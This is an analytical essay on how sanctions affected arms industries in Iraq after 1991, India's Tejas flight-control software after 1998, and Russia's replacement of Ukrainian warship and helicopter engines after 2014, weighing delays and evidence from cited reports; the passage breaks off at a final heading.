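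From 1982 Saddam Hussein invested in domestic arms factories, mainly to make weapons that foreigners would not sell him. Engineers more than doubled the range of the Soviet Scud missile, from 300 to 650 kilometres, partly by cutting its warhead from one ton to 300 kilograms. From 1986 they fitted old T-55 tanks with British guns and better electronics, and later added layers of steel, polyurethane and aluminium armour. The first tanks with this armour reached the army only near the end of the war.

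Iraq displayed a tank called the Lion of Babylon as one of its own products at a Baghdad arms exhibition in 1989. The CIA's *Near East and South Asia Review* (1989) identified it as a Soviet-designed T-72, probably made in Poland, on which the only Iraqi item was a brass lion welded to the front. The agency judged that Iraq had become relatively self-sufficient only in some small arms, ammunition and explosives, though it could also repair tanks and artillery and make some spare parts. Its engineers were better at combining foreign equipment, and were upgrading some weapons this way before Iraq could make most of their parts. They had fitted a Soviet MiG-23 with the kind of refuelling probe used on a French Mirage, and put a French-designed radar into a Soviet transport jet, though the CIA thought the radar aircraft was still in early testing.

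The Military Industrialization Commission (MIC), created in 1987, ran the maintenance and upgrading of Iraq's weapons under Saddam's son-in-law, Husayn Kamil. By 1990 the ministry Kamil had built around it supervised over 100 factories, plants and research centres, about 35 of which worked directly on arms. These figures come from *The Organizational Structure of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes*, a history by UNMOVIC, the UN commission that inspected Iraq's weapons in 2002 and 2003. The missile, chemical and biological programmes employed more than 2,000 managers, scientists and engineers. Kamil moved resources from maintenance and repair to these programmes, and nobody was willing to challenge him. Iraq was therefore neglecting its existing weapons even before the embargo made them hard to replace.

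### The years without money

The sanctions went further than an arms embargo because they also blocked most of Iraq's oil exports. The MIC had received a substantial share of oil revenue in the 1980s but received none after 1991. South Africa and Iran could pay smugglers a premium, but for several years Iraq had little money to do so.

American and allied bombing in 1991 destroyed MIC plants along with much of the country's infrastructure. Iraqi engineers restored refineries and power stations by September, which shows that they could still manage large and urgent repairs. Staff from the MIC and the nuclear programme did much of this civilian work, so they had less time for weapons. Iraq also had to prove to UN inspectors that it had not used a machine tool in a banned weapons programme, or the tool would be destroyed.

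In August 1995 Kamil fled to Jordan, reportedly with several million dollars from MIC accounts. The authorities questioned many of his former staff, and the rest feared they would be next. His eventual successor, Dayf Ahmad, reportedly complained that his budget was only $5 million a year, when producing ordinary arms and ammunition required at least $50 million. He had no money for spare parts or raw materials.

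Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, who replaced Ahmad in March 1997, disputed this. He claimed that Ahmad had not even spent the foreign currency he received, and described idle plants, corruption, weak quality control and workers who lacked technical skills. Amir al-Sa'di, who had organised the industry in the 1970s, denied that skills had declined and blamed the lack of money. Neither man was neutral, since Huwaysh's account made his own achievements look greater and al-Sa'di was defending a workforce he had helped to train.

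### How the money came back

In 1997 the UN's Oil-for-Food Programme began letting Iraq sell oil to pay for humanitarian goods. Iraq chose its own customers and suppliers, and used this control to collect illegal payments. The UN raised the limit on oil sales in 1999 and later removed it. The budget of Iraq's Military Industrialization Commission (MIC) grew as a result.

| Period | Money | People and plants |
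|---|---|---|
| 1988 to 1990 | $20 billion committed to arms industries after the war with Iran | About 35 establishments working directly on arms; over 2,000 specialists in three weapons programmes |
| 1991 to 1995 | No oil revenue | Staff rebuild refineries, power stations and bridges; some specialists leave |
| 1996 to early 1997 | 15.5 billion dinars in 1996; $5 million a year, according to Ahmad | Wages below subsistence; many plants idle or underused |
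| 2002 | 700 billion dinars; about $364 million in foreign contracts | Higher wages and bonuses; university researchers work on MIC projects |

The budget in dinars rose about 45-fold, but these figures do not appear to allow for inflation, so the real increase was probably much smaller. The foreign contracts are a better sign of recovery, since they alone came to seven times the minimum annual budget that Ahmad had wanted. But some of them were long-term, so Iraq may not have spent the whole sum in one year.

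Huwaysh also built a more organised smuggling system. In November 1997 Saddam approved a plan for the intelligence service to help the MIC buy abroad, and a special office handled secret contracts with Russia, Belarus, Yugoslavia, Ukraine and Bulgaria. The Iraq Survey Group identified three main front companies, with intelligence officers among their managers. Huwaysh created two of them to compete with the first. According to an Iraqi official cited by the Group, many of the Russian contracts were for technical assistance. They covered guidance systems, aerodynamic structures and a test bench for missile engines. Iraq was therefore trying to buy engineering advice as well as parts.

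Huwaysh credited his reforms, which included strict planning, training and quality control. Al-Sa'di replied that government establishments already commonly used such measures. The money, the reforms, the new smuggling channels and the departure of the UN inspectors in December 1998 all came within two years, so their effects are hard to separate. But the higher wages and the foreign contracts depended on the money.

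### The Al Samoud missile

The Al Samoud was a surface-to-surface missile built around the engine of the SA-2, a Soviet air-defence missile. The 1991 ceasefire terms let Iraq keep missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometres, so it could develop a short-range missile openly. Al-Sa'di supervised the project from 1993 to 1995. In March 1997 Saddam summoned Ahmad and his subordinates, partly to discuss their lack of progress on the Al Samoud.

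Iraqi engineers already knew the SA-2 well but had trouble converting it. According to the Washington Institute, an American research centre, they first tried secretly to turn it into a surface-to-surface missile, and every flight test failed. They had more success when they combined its engine with a design based partly on the Scud. NTI, an organisation that tracks weapons programmes, reports that a related liquid-fuelled design was unstable in flight and that technicians had to enlarge it.

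The final version, the Al Samoud 2, was in production when inspectors returned in late 2002. UNMOVIC's *The development of Iraq's missile capabilities* (2003) traces where the missile's parts came from.

| Part | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Engine | About 380 imported SA-2 engines, and others from about 180 of Iraq's own SA-2 missiles | Powered the missile, but Iraq struggled to make or modify it |
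| Guidance and control | Some imported systems; gyroscopes, batteries and other parts from SA-2s, SA-3s and an old air-to-air missile | Stable flight but relatively poor performance |
| Airframe | Iraqi design drawing on the Scud, widened from 500 to 760 millimetres | Several test flights of more than 150 kilometres |
| Fuel and oxidiser | Old stocks that Iraq reprocessed, and some new oxidiser | A test of a more energetic fuel in SA-2 engines failed |
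| Launcher | Iraqi design based on earlier work on Scud launchers | Versions with one and two launching arms |

Iraq's work on the SA-2 engine shows most clearly what it lacked without the Soviet maker. The Soviets had spent years designing and testing the engine, and it kept working when Iraqi engineers mounted it in a different missile. When the engineers tried a new fuel, the Soviet test results no longer applied, so they had to find out for themselves what the engine could tolerate, and they gave up. UNMOVIC thought it unlikely that Iraq could soon produce a larger engine with a new turbopump, the part that forces fuel into the combustion chamber, even though its engineers had once acquired the knowledge to design one.

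Salvage also limited how many missiles Iraq could build. If each of the 180 SA-2s yielded one usable engine, Iraq had about 560 engines in all, including any it used up in tests. Taking SA-2s apart also left fewer for air defence, although some may already have been too old to fire. The supply of guidance parts was limited in the same way. From 1998 Iraq imported modern gyroscopes and other components for a digital guidance system, but its engineers had not finished the system by March 2003.

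The Al Samoud 2 failed because it flew too far, not because of these weaknesses. In February 2003 an international panel judged it capable of exceeding the permitted 150 kilometres, and inspectors supervised the destruction of most of the missiles before the invasion began. UNMOVIC (2005) dates this version's development to between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country. The project had started in about 1993, so Iraq took about nine years to bring a missile with a borrowed engine into production.

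### What else restarted

Work on solid-fuel missiles increased substantially after the inspectors left. The most advanced was the Al-Fatah, which had a stated range of 144 kilometres, and Iraq had already given some early unguided versions to the army. UN limits on the size of propellant mixers forced workers to fill each motor in five batches. They still had trouble making the motors, largely because the quality of the raw materials varied. Iraq could make equipment, including several new mixers, more easily than it could ensure the quality of the chemicals.

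Engineers also tried to improve a Chinese anti-ship missile by fitting the engine from a related model. In the first test, the engine failed shortly after launch. In the second, in August 2001, the missile flew 150 kilometres, beyond its design range of 95. The Iraqis tested satellite guidance for the same missile once, without success, and said they had dropped the project. These results come from Iraq's own declarations, which the inspectors did not have time to check.

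Evidence about aircraft, tanks and air defences is much weaker, and is not enough to estimate what share of any of them was serviceable in 2003. Iraq had a factory for repairing jet engines at Taji, near Baghdad. The Iraq Survey Group listed it among sites that might contain sensitive machine tools but did not visit it in late 2004, so its survey does not show how many engines the factory overhauled. Iraq's plans to build tanks and training aircraft had stalled during the war with Iran, before the embargo. By 1997 the defence ministry had lost confidence that the MIC could meet its needs.

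Iraq's air defences seem to have remained in poor condition. It was developing a longer-range air-defence missile and a stronger booster for the SA-2. Yet in February 2003, a month before the invasion, an Iraqi delegation was still asking for new air-defence equipment and for upgrades to its Soviet SA-6 and SA-8 missile systems and radars. Four Iraqi companies signed contracts with Russia's state arms exporter during the visit, too late for the work to help in the war.

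Safety is equally hard to measure. At the 1989 exhibition, before the embargo, Iraqi pilots broke safety rules several times, and people had to run from taxiing aircraft. Huwaysh later included safety and quality control in the MIC's plans, but there are no accident records to show whether either improved.

### Why so little came back

Bombing explains part of the delay. Engineers had to rebuild MIC plants, and coalition aircraft kept attacking some of the plants in later years. But when Ahmad described his difficulties in 1996 and 1997, he complained mainly about money, parts and materials. The MIC then expanded while the attacks continued, so damaged buildings were probably not the main obstacle by then.

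Fear also distorted decisions. In the Iraq Survey Group's main report (2004), its head, Charles Duelfer, describes ministers who tried to guess what Saddam wanted so that they would never have to refuse him. According to UNMOVIC, Kamil told Saddam before the embargo that production of the nerve agent VX was well advanced when it was far from finished, probably because he had relied on project managers who were afraid to admit failure. Such reports would have made it harder to decide which projects deserved scarce parts and engineers. However, officials had also feared Saddam in the 1980s, when they extended the Scud's range, and he did learn of the Al Samoud's problems in 1997. False reporting can therefore explain some of the waste, but not why the industry declined so sharply after 1991 or recovered after 1997.

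Iraq's access to foreign currency fits those dates much better. The embargo on parts was never tight enough to stop a buyer who could pay, as the 380 imported engines show. UNMOVIC (2004) also found that its evidence of missile purchases between 1999 and 2002 agreed well with the Iraq Survey Group's. The sanctions were most effective while they kept Iraq from earning foreign currency. Once Iraq could earn some, the ban on weapons parts mainly made them slower and harder to obtain.

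The loss of skilled people is harder to judge. Some specialists emigrated or retired, others moved to civilian work, and the investigators thought that skills specific to banned weapons had probably decayed. Saddam gave selected scientists cash grants to keep them in the country. Enough engineers remained to develop several missiles after 1998, which supports al-Sa'di's view that money was the main shortage. But even with money, Iraq imported and salvaged the Al Samoud's engines instead of making them. Only about six years passed between the return of oil revenue and the invasion, too few to tell whether Iraq's engineers could have learned to make the engine.

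## India's flight-control software after the sanctions of 1998

After India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, the United States imposed sanctions that forced American companies to stop work on the flight controls of the Light Combat Aircraft, a fighter that had not yet flown and was later renamed Tejas. This was one country's embargo, unlike the UN's embargo on South Africa. *International Embargoes and Defense Industries* (Berwaldt and da Silva, 2022) includes both cases in a comparison of four countries. India still had money, other suppliers and engineers who had worked with the Americans for five years, but it lost help in testing safety-critical software. That help resembles an AI developer's safety support more closely than a supply of turbine disks does.

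The government approved the aircraft in August 1983 and expected development to take eight to ten years. It wanted to replace the air force's Soviet MiG-21s and regain the ability to design fighters, which it had lost after the Marut. Two state laboratories in Bangalore did most of the flight-control work. The National Aerospace Laboratories (NAL) led the team that wrote the control laws, the formulas that determine how the aircraft responds to its pilot. The Aeronautical Development Establishment (ADE) was responsible for the computers and software that run the control laws.

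### Why the aircraft needs a computer

In a conventional aircraft, a gust that raises the nose also adds lift behind the centre of gravity, which pushes the nose back down. The designers of the Light Combat Aircraft gave up this stability to make it more agile. The extra lift acts ahead of the centre of gravity, so a small upward movement of the nose leads to a larger one. If the movement doubled every half second, one degree would become sixteen in two seconds. No pilot could reliably correct that by hand, so computers read the motion sensors and adjust the control surfaces many times a second.

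Control laws that correct too weakly let the nose keep moving away from its intended angle, and laws that correct too strongly or too late make the aircraft swing up and down. Good laws can still fail if a programmer codes them wrongly or if an actuator (the device that moves a control surface) responds too slowly. Engineers therefore need several kinds of test, with different combinations of real and simulated parts.

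| Test | What is real | What is simulated | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground simulator | The pilot | The aircraft and its flight | Control laws that make the aircraft hard to fly |
| Engineering test station | The flight computer and its software | Sensor signals and flight | Coding errors and badly handled computer failures |
| Iron bird, a ground rig | The computer, actuators and hydraulics | Flight | Parts that work alone but not together |
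| In-flight simulation | The pilot and the motion of flight | The new aircraft's handling, which another aircraft imitates | Handling problems that appear only in the air |

India carried out in-flight simulations in 1995 and 1996, according to *Radiance in Indian Skies* (Rajkumar and Srikanth, 2021), a history published by India's defence research organisation. IDRW, an Indian defence website, identifies the aircraft as a modified American F-16. Calspan, which supports this F-16, advertises a test on it as equivalent to flying the prototype. That can be true only of the handling, because the F-16 does not carry the prototype's own computers and actuators.

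### What the Americans contributed

ADE's American partner belonged in turn to General Electric, Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems, so accounts of the project give it different names. It offered a flight-control system that was already in use, but the Indians chose to design a new one jointly and accepted the extra risk. ADE's own account, which an Indian defence blog published as Tarmak007's *Surviving Sanctions only to become World-Beaters* (2011), describes how the two sides divided the work:

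- The Americans designed half of the computer's main circuit board, including a custom chip, and ADE designed the half with the processor.
- ADE wrote the main flight software. The Americans specified a backup program, which ADE then designed, coded and tested.
- ADE built five engineering test stations and installed two of them at the American plant.
- Both sides were to integrate and test the complete system, and the Americans were to help certify it.

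The American company also supplied the sensors and actuators, but V. S. Arunachalam, a former scientific adviser to India's defence minister, writes in Rajkumar and Srikanth's book that the United States refused to help with the control laws. India developed them itself, and Tarmak007's *CLAW-ING AHEAD* (2012) dates NAL's team to 1992. In the Ministry of Science and Technology's *Technology Sanctions Imposed by U.S* (2002), a minister told Parliament that the sanctions had affected only one of his ministry's projects, a light transport aircraft at NAL. He may have left out the fighter because it was a defence ministry project, but his answer is consistent with Arunachalam's account.

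ADE had little experience in 1993. V. Kala, who later directed its work on the fighter's flight controls, recalled a team of four designers and four testers. The team learned to program in a restricted version of Ada and to hold formal reviews under American military standards. ADE credits its partner with giving it confidence in these methods. By 1998 ADE had the source code for the main program, so its engineers could change and retest the software without American permission.

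### What stopped in May 1998

On 15 May 1998 five Indian engineers were working at Lockheed Martin when their computers went blank at about 11 a.m. One of them, Asha Garg, told Tarmak007 (2011) that the Americans ordered them to stop and take nothing with them. ADE's director, P. S. Krishnan, recalled that before the nuclear tests A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, a senior defence scientist, had urged the team to work faster but had not said why. Krishnan later concluded that Kalam had expected sanctions.

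US officials impounded two flight-control computers and their test equipment, as Gethin reported in 1999. According to ADE, two of its own test stations remained locked up for four years. The embargo also stopped deliveries of sensors and actuators and interrupted tests of whether the actuators could withstand service conditions.

Flight International reported in 1998 that Lockheed Martin estimated about 75 per cent of the work was complete. The Indian software was being verified at Lockheed Martin's plant when the embargo began. The company thought India could finish alone but would need more than a year. General Electric had already delivered two F404 engines for the first prototypes, so the aircraft still had engines despite the embargo.

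### Deciding that the software was safe to fly

India still had three test stations, which ADE ran round the clock, and nine flight-control computers built with the state company Bharat Electronics, six of them fit to fly. The American custom chips caused more trouble because ADE lacked full information about them. ADE later began a separate project to replace the American parts in the computer. A new Indian flight-control computer first flew on a Tejas on 19 February 2024, according to Airforce Technology's *Indian Air Force integrates flight control system to Tejas Mk1A fighter*.

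ADE's most important change to the software was to remove the backup program. The flight computer has four identical channels, so the aircraft can survive if one breaks. But all four run the same program, and a mistake in it could affect them all at once. A backup program offers some protection against this. After the sanctions, ADE disabled the switch to the backup and took its logic out of the software. ADE does not explain why, though the loss of the partner that had specified the backup may have contributed. Removing the backup eliminated the risk of a faulty switchover but left the aircraft dependent on one program. ADE acknowledged that it then needed greater confidence in that program.

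Two committees reportedly met every week to resolve problems, one covering the whole flight-control system and the other the iron bird. Test pilots and the certification agency had seats on the iron bird committee. Pilots also used ADE's simulator to practise handling failures in parts of the system. Rajiv Kothiyal, who was to make the first flight, came every day.

Barks (2026) reports in *Tejas* that the team ran the flight-control computer for 50 hours without a fault before the flight. This was weak evidence that the system met ADE's requirement, a chance of losing control of no more than one in ten million per hour. If faults occur at a constant rate, 50 hours without one rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a rate above about one fault every 17 hours. Showing in the same way that the system met the requirement would take about 30 million hours without a fault. The decision to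 fly therefore had to rest mainly on the reviews, the tests of simulated failures and the pilots' judgement.

Air Marshal Philip Rajkumar chaired the review board and signed the form that released the aircraft for flight. He also headed the flight-test centre and had tried the control laws on the ground and in the air, so he knew the evidence well but was not an independent judge. On 4 January 2001 Kothiyal flew the first prototype for 18 minutes. He said afterwards that it had felt like flying the simulator, which suggests that the engineers had modelled the aircraft accurately, at least for a short first flight. The complete flight-control system was not certified until January 2011 (Indian Defence Information, 2011).

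The test organisation had weaknesses. Tarmak007 reports that the iron bird team got no credit at project celebrations and that the aircraft's manufacturer, Hindustan Aeronautics, did not send it extra staff until 2007, six years after the prototypes began flying.

### How much delay the sanctions caused

The Public Accounts Committee's *Design, Development, Manufacture and Induction of Light Combat Aircraft (LCA)* (2018), a parliamentary report based on a 2015 audit, gives the planned and actual dates.

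| Step | Planned date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| First aircraft leaves the factory | June 1995 | November 1995 |
| First aircraft flies | December 1996 | January 2001 |
| Second aircraft flies | September 1997 | June 2002 |
| Both complete 210 hours of test flying | June 1998 | Only 124 hours by March 2004 |
| Initial clearance for military use | December 2005 (set in 2001) | December 2013 |

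The first flight was just over four years late. When the sanctions began, the target had apparently already slipped two years, to December 1998, which Flight International blamed mainly on problems with the flight controls. The sanctions could therefore have caused at most roughly 25 months of the delay, and less if the December target was unrealistic. Lockheed Martin's estimate that about a year's work was left in May 1998 gives a similar result. With American help, the aircraft might have flown in mid-1999, some 20 months earlier than it did.

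An audit for the year to March 1998 also criticised the project for delays in "almost every vital component", including the airframe, radar, engine and flight controls (quoted in Joseph, 1999, *CAG drops a bombshell on DRDO*). However, the auditors published their report in December 1999 and included some events after March 1998, so it may partly describe the situation after the sanctions. The planned dates are better evidence that the project was already in trouble.

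The first flight came two years and eight months after the nuclear tests, so the embargo cannot have delayed it by five years, as Flight International claimed in a 2002 report on the resumption of American supplies. That interval is how long India took to recover and reach a first flight. Counting from 1992, when NAL formed its control-law team, reaching that flight took almost nine years.

Sanctions explain even less of the delay after 2001. The defence ministry attributed the missed dates largely to the air force's changing requirements and late decisions, while the auditors cited repeated design changes and a shortage of test aircraft.

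### The safety record and the imported parts

India regained the ability to test and change the software but still needed American hardware. The first two prototypes flew with sensors and actuators that had arrived before the embargo. In 2002 BAE Systems received a $20 million contract for six more sets. Moog, the American maker of the actuators, was to finish the interrupted tests, which means the first aircraft had flown before the actuators' planned testing was complete.

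The flight-test record was nevertheless good. Fourteen prototypes had made more than 2,400 flights by the time the Tejas joined the air force in July 2016 (Aviation & Defence Universe, 2016). Rajkumar and Srikanth's book puts the total at almost 5,000 by 2021. It quotes V. K. Aatre, another former scientific adviser, as saying that the aircraft went from first flight to operational service without a major accident. Aatre is not an independent source, because he helped to run the programme, but the crash of a prototype would have been hard to hide. Five thousand flights without a loss would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a loss rate above about one in 1,700 flights, although the software changed during those years.

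The ministry also told the parliamentary committee that groundings to modify the escape system and some pipework had delayed flight tests. Like the retirement of South Africa's Shackletons, these groundings suggest that safety checks were working. Two Tejas fighters have since crashed in air force service, in March 2024 and November 2025, and the second crash killed the pilot. These crashes are evidence against the software only if investigators trace them to the flight controls.

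The engine remained foreign. India had begun developing its own, the Kaveri, in 1989 and planned to use it in production aircraft. Aatre writes that the Kaveri fell behind the rest of the programme, so India imported F404s for the first production batch and for later aircraft. Auditors in 2015 put the aircraft's Indian content at about 35 per cent, half the share its developers claimed. The Tribune reported that the auditors named the engine and the flight-control actuators among the shortfalls. By then, the government had approved an imported engine for the next version, the Mark II.

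## Russia's replacement of Ukrainian engines after 2014

The Ukrainian factories that Russia lost as suppliers in 2014 had served its forces since Soviet times, when both countries belonged to one arms industry, whereas India's American partner had worked on India's fighter for only five years when sanctions began. Zorya-Mashproekt, in the southern Ukrainian city of Mykolaiv, made gas turbines for Russian warships. Motor Sich, in Zaporizhzhia, made engines for nearly all Russian-designed helicopters and, according to Janes, had a virtual monopoly on certain military types until 2014.

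Russia had kept more of the helicopter engine industry than the naval one. Klimov, a company in St Petersburg, had designed the VK-2500 helicopter engine and assembled it from Motor Sich's parts, according to ATO.ru's *Growing own competence*. A Russian plant at Kolomna made diesel engines for ships, but nobody in Russia made naval gas turbines. Forecast International's *Russia to Begin Producing Naval Engines* (2017) quotes Dmitry Rogozin, then a deputy prime minister, acknowledging that workers in Mykolaiv had until then assembled every naval gas turbine.

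Ukraine banned exports of these engines in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. The chief designer at Kolomna complained that Ukraine was withholding turbines Russia had already paid for, according to The Moscow Times' *Construction of Russian Next-Generation Warship Delayed by Ukraine Export Ban*. Some helicopter engines may have kept arriving a little longer, since Sputnik (2015), a Russian state news agency, dates the Ukrainian president's decree against military cooperation to September 2015.

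Russia already had some engines and designs when it began replacing Ukrainian supplies. Five new frigates had Ukrainian turbines, according to a shipbuilders' statement carried by PortNews. Klimov had the drawings for its helicopter engine and was building a factory to make it. UEC-Saturn, an engine maker in Rybinsk, had begun designing a naval turbine some years earlier, according to a blog post, *Saturn enterprise gas turbine engines for Russian Navy* (2017). A Russian expert quoted by Naval News (2021) said Saturn had to develop its engines "from scratch", but the blog's account is more plausible because Saturn was already starting to manufacture the turbines for two ships by 2015.

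### The hulls sold to India

In 2014 Russia was building frigates of two classes, Project 11356 and Project 22350, and both used Ukrainian turbines. It had ordered engines for six Project 11356 ships, but Ukraine had delivered them for only three. Shipyards had already started building two of the other three.

Russian officials began looking for a buyer for three frigates left without Ukrainian engines. In October 2015 an unnamed official said India could have the ships if it first bought the engines from Ukraine, according to Sputnik's *Russia May Sell to India 3 Frigates Idling Without Ukraine-Supplied Engines* (2015). India agreed to do this for two of them. Its defence ministry approved $75 million for the Ukrainian turbines in August 2017, according to Sputnik's *India to Buy $75 million Ukrainian Engines for Russia Made Frigates* (2017). In October 2018 India signed a $950 million contract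 with Russia for the ships. According to Janes, India ordered eight turbines from Ukraine in all, enough for these two frigates and two more that an Indian shipyard would build under licence.

Ukraine agreed to equip two Russian-built hulls once they were no longer meant for the Russian navy. Russia recovered its money from the sale, but its navy lost the ships. If Russia had waited for a domestic engine, the hulls would have sat idle until at least 2020, when a substitute was then expected. According to UNN's *Russia failed to complete new frigates without Ukrainian engines*, a Ukrainian navy spokesman later described the sale as proof that Russia's attempts to make its own engines had failed. His claim holds for these hulls, but Saturn eventually supplied turbines for Project 22350.

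### The turbine and the gearbox

A Project 22350 frigate has two propeller shafts, each driven by a 5,200-horsepower diesel engine at cruising speed and a 27,500-horsepower gas turbine at high speed. A reduction gearbox between the engines and the shaft lets either engine drive the propeller and slows the turbine's rotation to a speed the propeller can use. Russian engineers call the turbine, diesel and gearbox together an M55R unit, and each frigate needs two.

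Zorya-Mashproekt had made the turbines and gearboxes for the first two frigates, so Russia had to replace both before it could finish the third, the *Admiral Golovko*. The Severnaya Verf shipyard in St Petersburg had laid down the ship in February 2012. Saturn took on the turbine, and Zvezda, a St Petersburg maker of diesel engines and transmissions, took on the gearbox.

| Step | Planned date | What happened | Time since the 2014 cut-off |
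|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn's turbine ready | Late 2017 to spring 2018 | Prototype passed its tests by early 2018; a turbine reached the shipyard by February 2020 | About 4 years; nearly 6 years |
| Zvezda's gearbox ready | Needed at the same time as the turbine | Work began in 2017; trials ended in October 2020 | Over 6 years |
| Turbines in the *Golovko* | Before launch, in normal practice | December 2020, seven months after launch | Over 6 years |
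| *Golovko* at sea | Earlier than 2022 | Sea trials began in November 2022 | Over 8 years |
| *Golovko* in the fleet | About 2020, later October 2022 | Still not delivered in October 2023 | Over 9 years |

The turbine was harder to design, but the gearbox arrived later. In February 2020 the turbine was already at the shipyard while Zvezda was still testing the gearbox (Naval News, 2020). Zvezda had never made a gearbox nearly as powerful, although the 2017 blog post had predicted that a Russian one "should not prove massively challenging". In an earlier press release, the company had called a 12,000-horsepower transmission unique (PortNews, *Zvezda firm manufactures a reverse gear unit for the Boikiy patrol ship*, 2010). The frigate's gearbox had to carry more than twice that power from the turbine alone.

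Army Recognition's *Russian navy Project 22350 Admiral Gorshkov-class frigate reducers undergo successful trials* (2020) reports that the finished gearbox weighed nearly 40 tons and had about 5,000 parts. Zvezda updated the technical documentation, prepared to produce the parts, and built a test bench, because a gearbox this powerful needs a rig that can load it fully on land. During the trials, its engineers had to change the gearbox design and upgrade the bench. The work took over three years, which is not slow for a first attempt. Much of the delay came from the three years between the cut-off and the start of Zvezda's work.

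Zvezda was also late delivering diesel engines for the navy's small Karakurt missile ships, which delayed the first two ships from one shipyard by a year, according to Realnoe Vremya's *In expectation of Zvezda*. The government made its new frigates depend on an already overstretched supplier by giving Zvezda the gearbox as well.

Officials described the replacement of Ukrainian engines as much further along than it was. In 2017 Yuri Borisov, then a deputy defence minister, said that everything was on schedule and that the first turbines would arrive in spring 2018, according to Army Recognition's *Project 22350 frigates Golovko, Isakov to get Russian power plants*. In 2018, by then a deputy prime minister, he considered the issue of replacing Ukrainian engines in ships and aircraft closed. According to The Moscow Times' *Despite Putin's Swagger, Russia Struggles to Modernise Its Navy* (2024),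 a Reuters report that appears to date from early 2019, Saturn's director had announced that serial production was under way, but no frigate yet had one of the engines. The defence ministry had reportedly not guaranteed how many it would buy.

The shipyard launched the hull of the *Golovko* in May 2020 without its turbines. Mladenov and Grozev (2021) noted in *Russia finally makes progress on naval gas turbines* that the defence ministry's own television channel dated their installation to December. Naval News, carrying a report from the state agency TASS, had misleadingly described the ship as launched with an entirely Russian power plant.

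Some sceptics were also wrong. In the Reuters report, the Ukrainian consultant Serhiy Zgurets expected full serial production to take at least five more years, but within two years Rostec, the state conglomerate that owns Saturn's parent company, announced the first serial delivery of an M55R. It later reported delivering a fourth, which made two ship sets, according to Naval News' *Russian Frigate Admiral Isakov Gets Fully Domestic Diesel Gas-Turbines*. Orders reached 12 units, enough for six frigates, with delivery due by 2025, according to PortNews' *The companies signed an agreement on supply of М55Р units*. These are the manufacturer's figures, but the *Golovko* did go to sea with the new engines, which shows that the Russian power plant works.

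Engines explain only part of the delay. The defence ministry sued Severnaya Verf after it missed the October 2022 deadline, and raised its claim from 240 million to 4.2 billion rubles (about $43 million). A Moscow court rejected the claim, according to Forecast International's *Russian Court Sides with Shipyard Over MoD Claim* (2023). The first ship of the class was also late, even though it had Ukrainian engines. At the end of 2015 the navy postponed its commissioning by another year, according to PONARS Eurasia, an academic network. *The Death of Gorshkov's Navy*, from the British defence institute RUSI, notes that by 2020 the navy had received only a third of the frigates in its ten-year plan. It blames bureaucracy and old-fashioned methods, such as building each ship up from the bottom of the hull instead of joining large prefabricated sections. Getting turbines promptly would have helped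 the *Golovko*, but the ship would probably still have been late.

### Klimov's helicopter engine

The VK-2500 is a more powerful version of Klimov's older TV3-117 engine, with a longer service life and digital controls. It powers the Mi-28 and Ka-52 attack helicopters and newer versions of the Mi-8 transport. In 2008, six years before the cut-off, the Russian government decided to make the whole engine in St Petersburg. In 2011, a state bank lent Klimov 4.95 billion rubles, about $165 million, for the project.

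Klimov was therefore well prepared by 2014, but far behind its own plan. Vanesev (2014), a journalist in Moscow, reported a Russian forecast that the country would need no imported helicopter engines by the end of 2015. In June 2015 the United Engine Corporation, the Rostec subsidiary that includes both Klimov and Saturn, described production of the VK-2500 as "fully localized". That December, Rostec's head, Sergei Chemezov, admitted that Klimov had made only about 30 engines that year, when Russia needed 300.

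| Year | Engines planned or forecast | Engines reported made or delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 50 | Unknown |
| 2015 | 500 | About 30 |
| 2016 | 200 | 60 |
| 2017 | 100 to 130 | Unknown |

Both the June and December statements could be true. "Localized" may have meant that Russian companies could make every part, even if they could produce few complete sets. Shephard's *VK-2500 engines in production* describes the 60 engines of 2016 as made entirely from Russian parts. They were enough for 30 twin-engined helicopters and covered a fifth of the annual need that Chemezov had given. The shortage was serious because Russian helicopter makers relied on this one family of engines for almost all their commercially successful models, according to Key.Aero's *Power struggle*.

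The date for complete replacement then slipped by four years. In April 2017 the corporation's chief executive, Alexander Artyukhov, promised President Vladimir Putin that Russia would fully replace Ukrainian helicopter engines by 2019, according to Russian Aviation's *Russia to complete import substitution program for helicopter engines by 2019* (2017). Klimov had moved production to a new plant near St Petersburg by that year. Full production of an improved version, the VK-2500P, began in late 2020, according to the manufacturer's statement in Airframer's *UEC Klimov ramps up production of the VK-2500P turboshaft engines*.

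It is unclear whether Klimov ever reached 300 engines a year, but figures from the war in Ukraine suggest a substantial supply. *Red Star Rising* (Connolly 2026), a study of Russian arms production funded by the US military, compares FlightGlobal's lists of Russian aircraft, which show 116 Ka-52s in 2022 and 135 in 2025. Yet by January 2026 Oryx, a project that confirms losses from photographs and video, had counted 66 destroyed. If these figures are right, Russia added up to 85 Ka-52s, which would have needed about 170 engines. Some may have come from stocks or damaged helicopters, but the fleet could hardly have grown without new engines. Russian Defense Policy, an American blog, predicted after the Ukrainian ban that helicopter deliveries might slow but would not stop, and that seems to have been right.

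There is less evidence about whether the Russian-made engines are as safe as the Ukrainian ones. Artyukhov called them "much more reliable" in 2017, when only about a hundred had been made and few could have flown for long. Vanesev had pointed out in 2014 that the official forecast did not mention certification or the flying hours needed to give customers confidence in a new engine. China certified the VK-2500 for civil use in 2019, according to a Shephard report reprinted in Air University's *China Digs Deeper to Get to Aero Engines*. Certification by a foreign regulator is better evidence than the chief executive's praise, but it does not show how often the engines fail in military service.

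### Why the ships took longer

Klimov was delivering dozens of Russian-made engines two years after the cut-off, while the frigate *Golovko* had still not joined the fleet after nine years. Klimov's head start explains part of the difference. The company took eight years from the 2008 decision to reach 60 engines a year, against a target of 500.

Klimov also had less to learn than Saturn and Zvezda, which had to develop and test replacements for machines that the Ukrainian factory had supplied complete. Klimov had designed the VK-2500, held the technical data and already assembled the engine, so it needed new suppliers for parts whose shapes, materials and tolerances it knew. Other Russian engine companies could make some of them, including compressor parts.

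Missing parts also affected helicopters and frigates differently. If Klimov made 60 engines instead of 200, Russia could still finish 30 helicopters and keep others flying on their old engines. But a frigate could not be propelled by its turbines without gearboxes, however many turbines Russia made. The navy also needed very few gearboxes, two per ship, so before 2014 the cost of a Russian test bench would have been hard to justify while Ukraine was selling finished gearboxes.

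### The Ukrainian engines already in service

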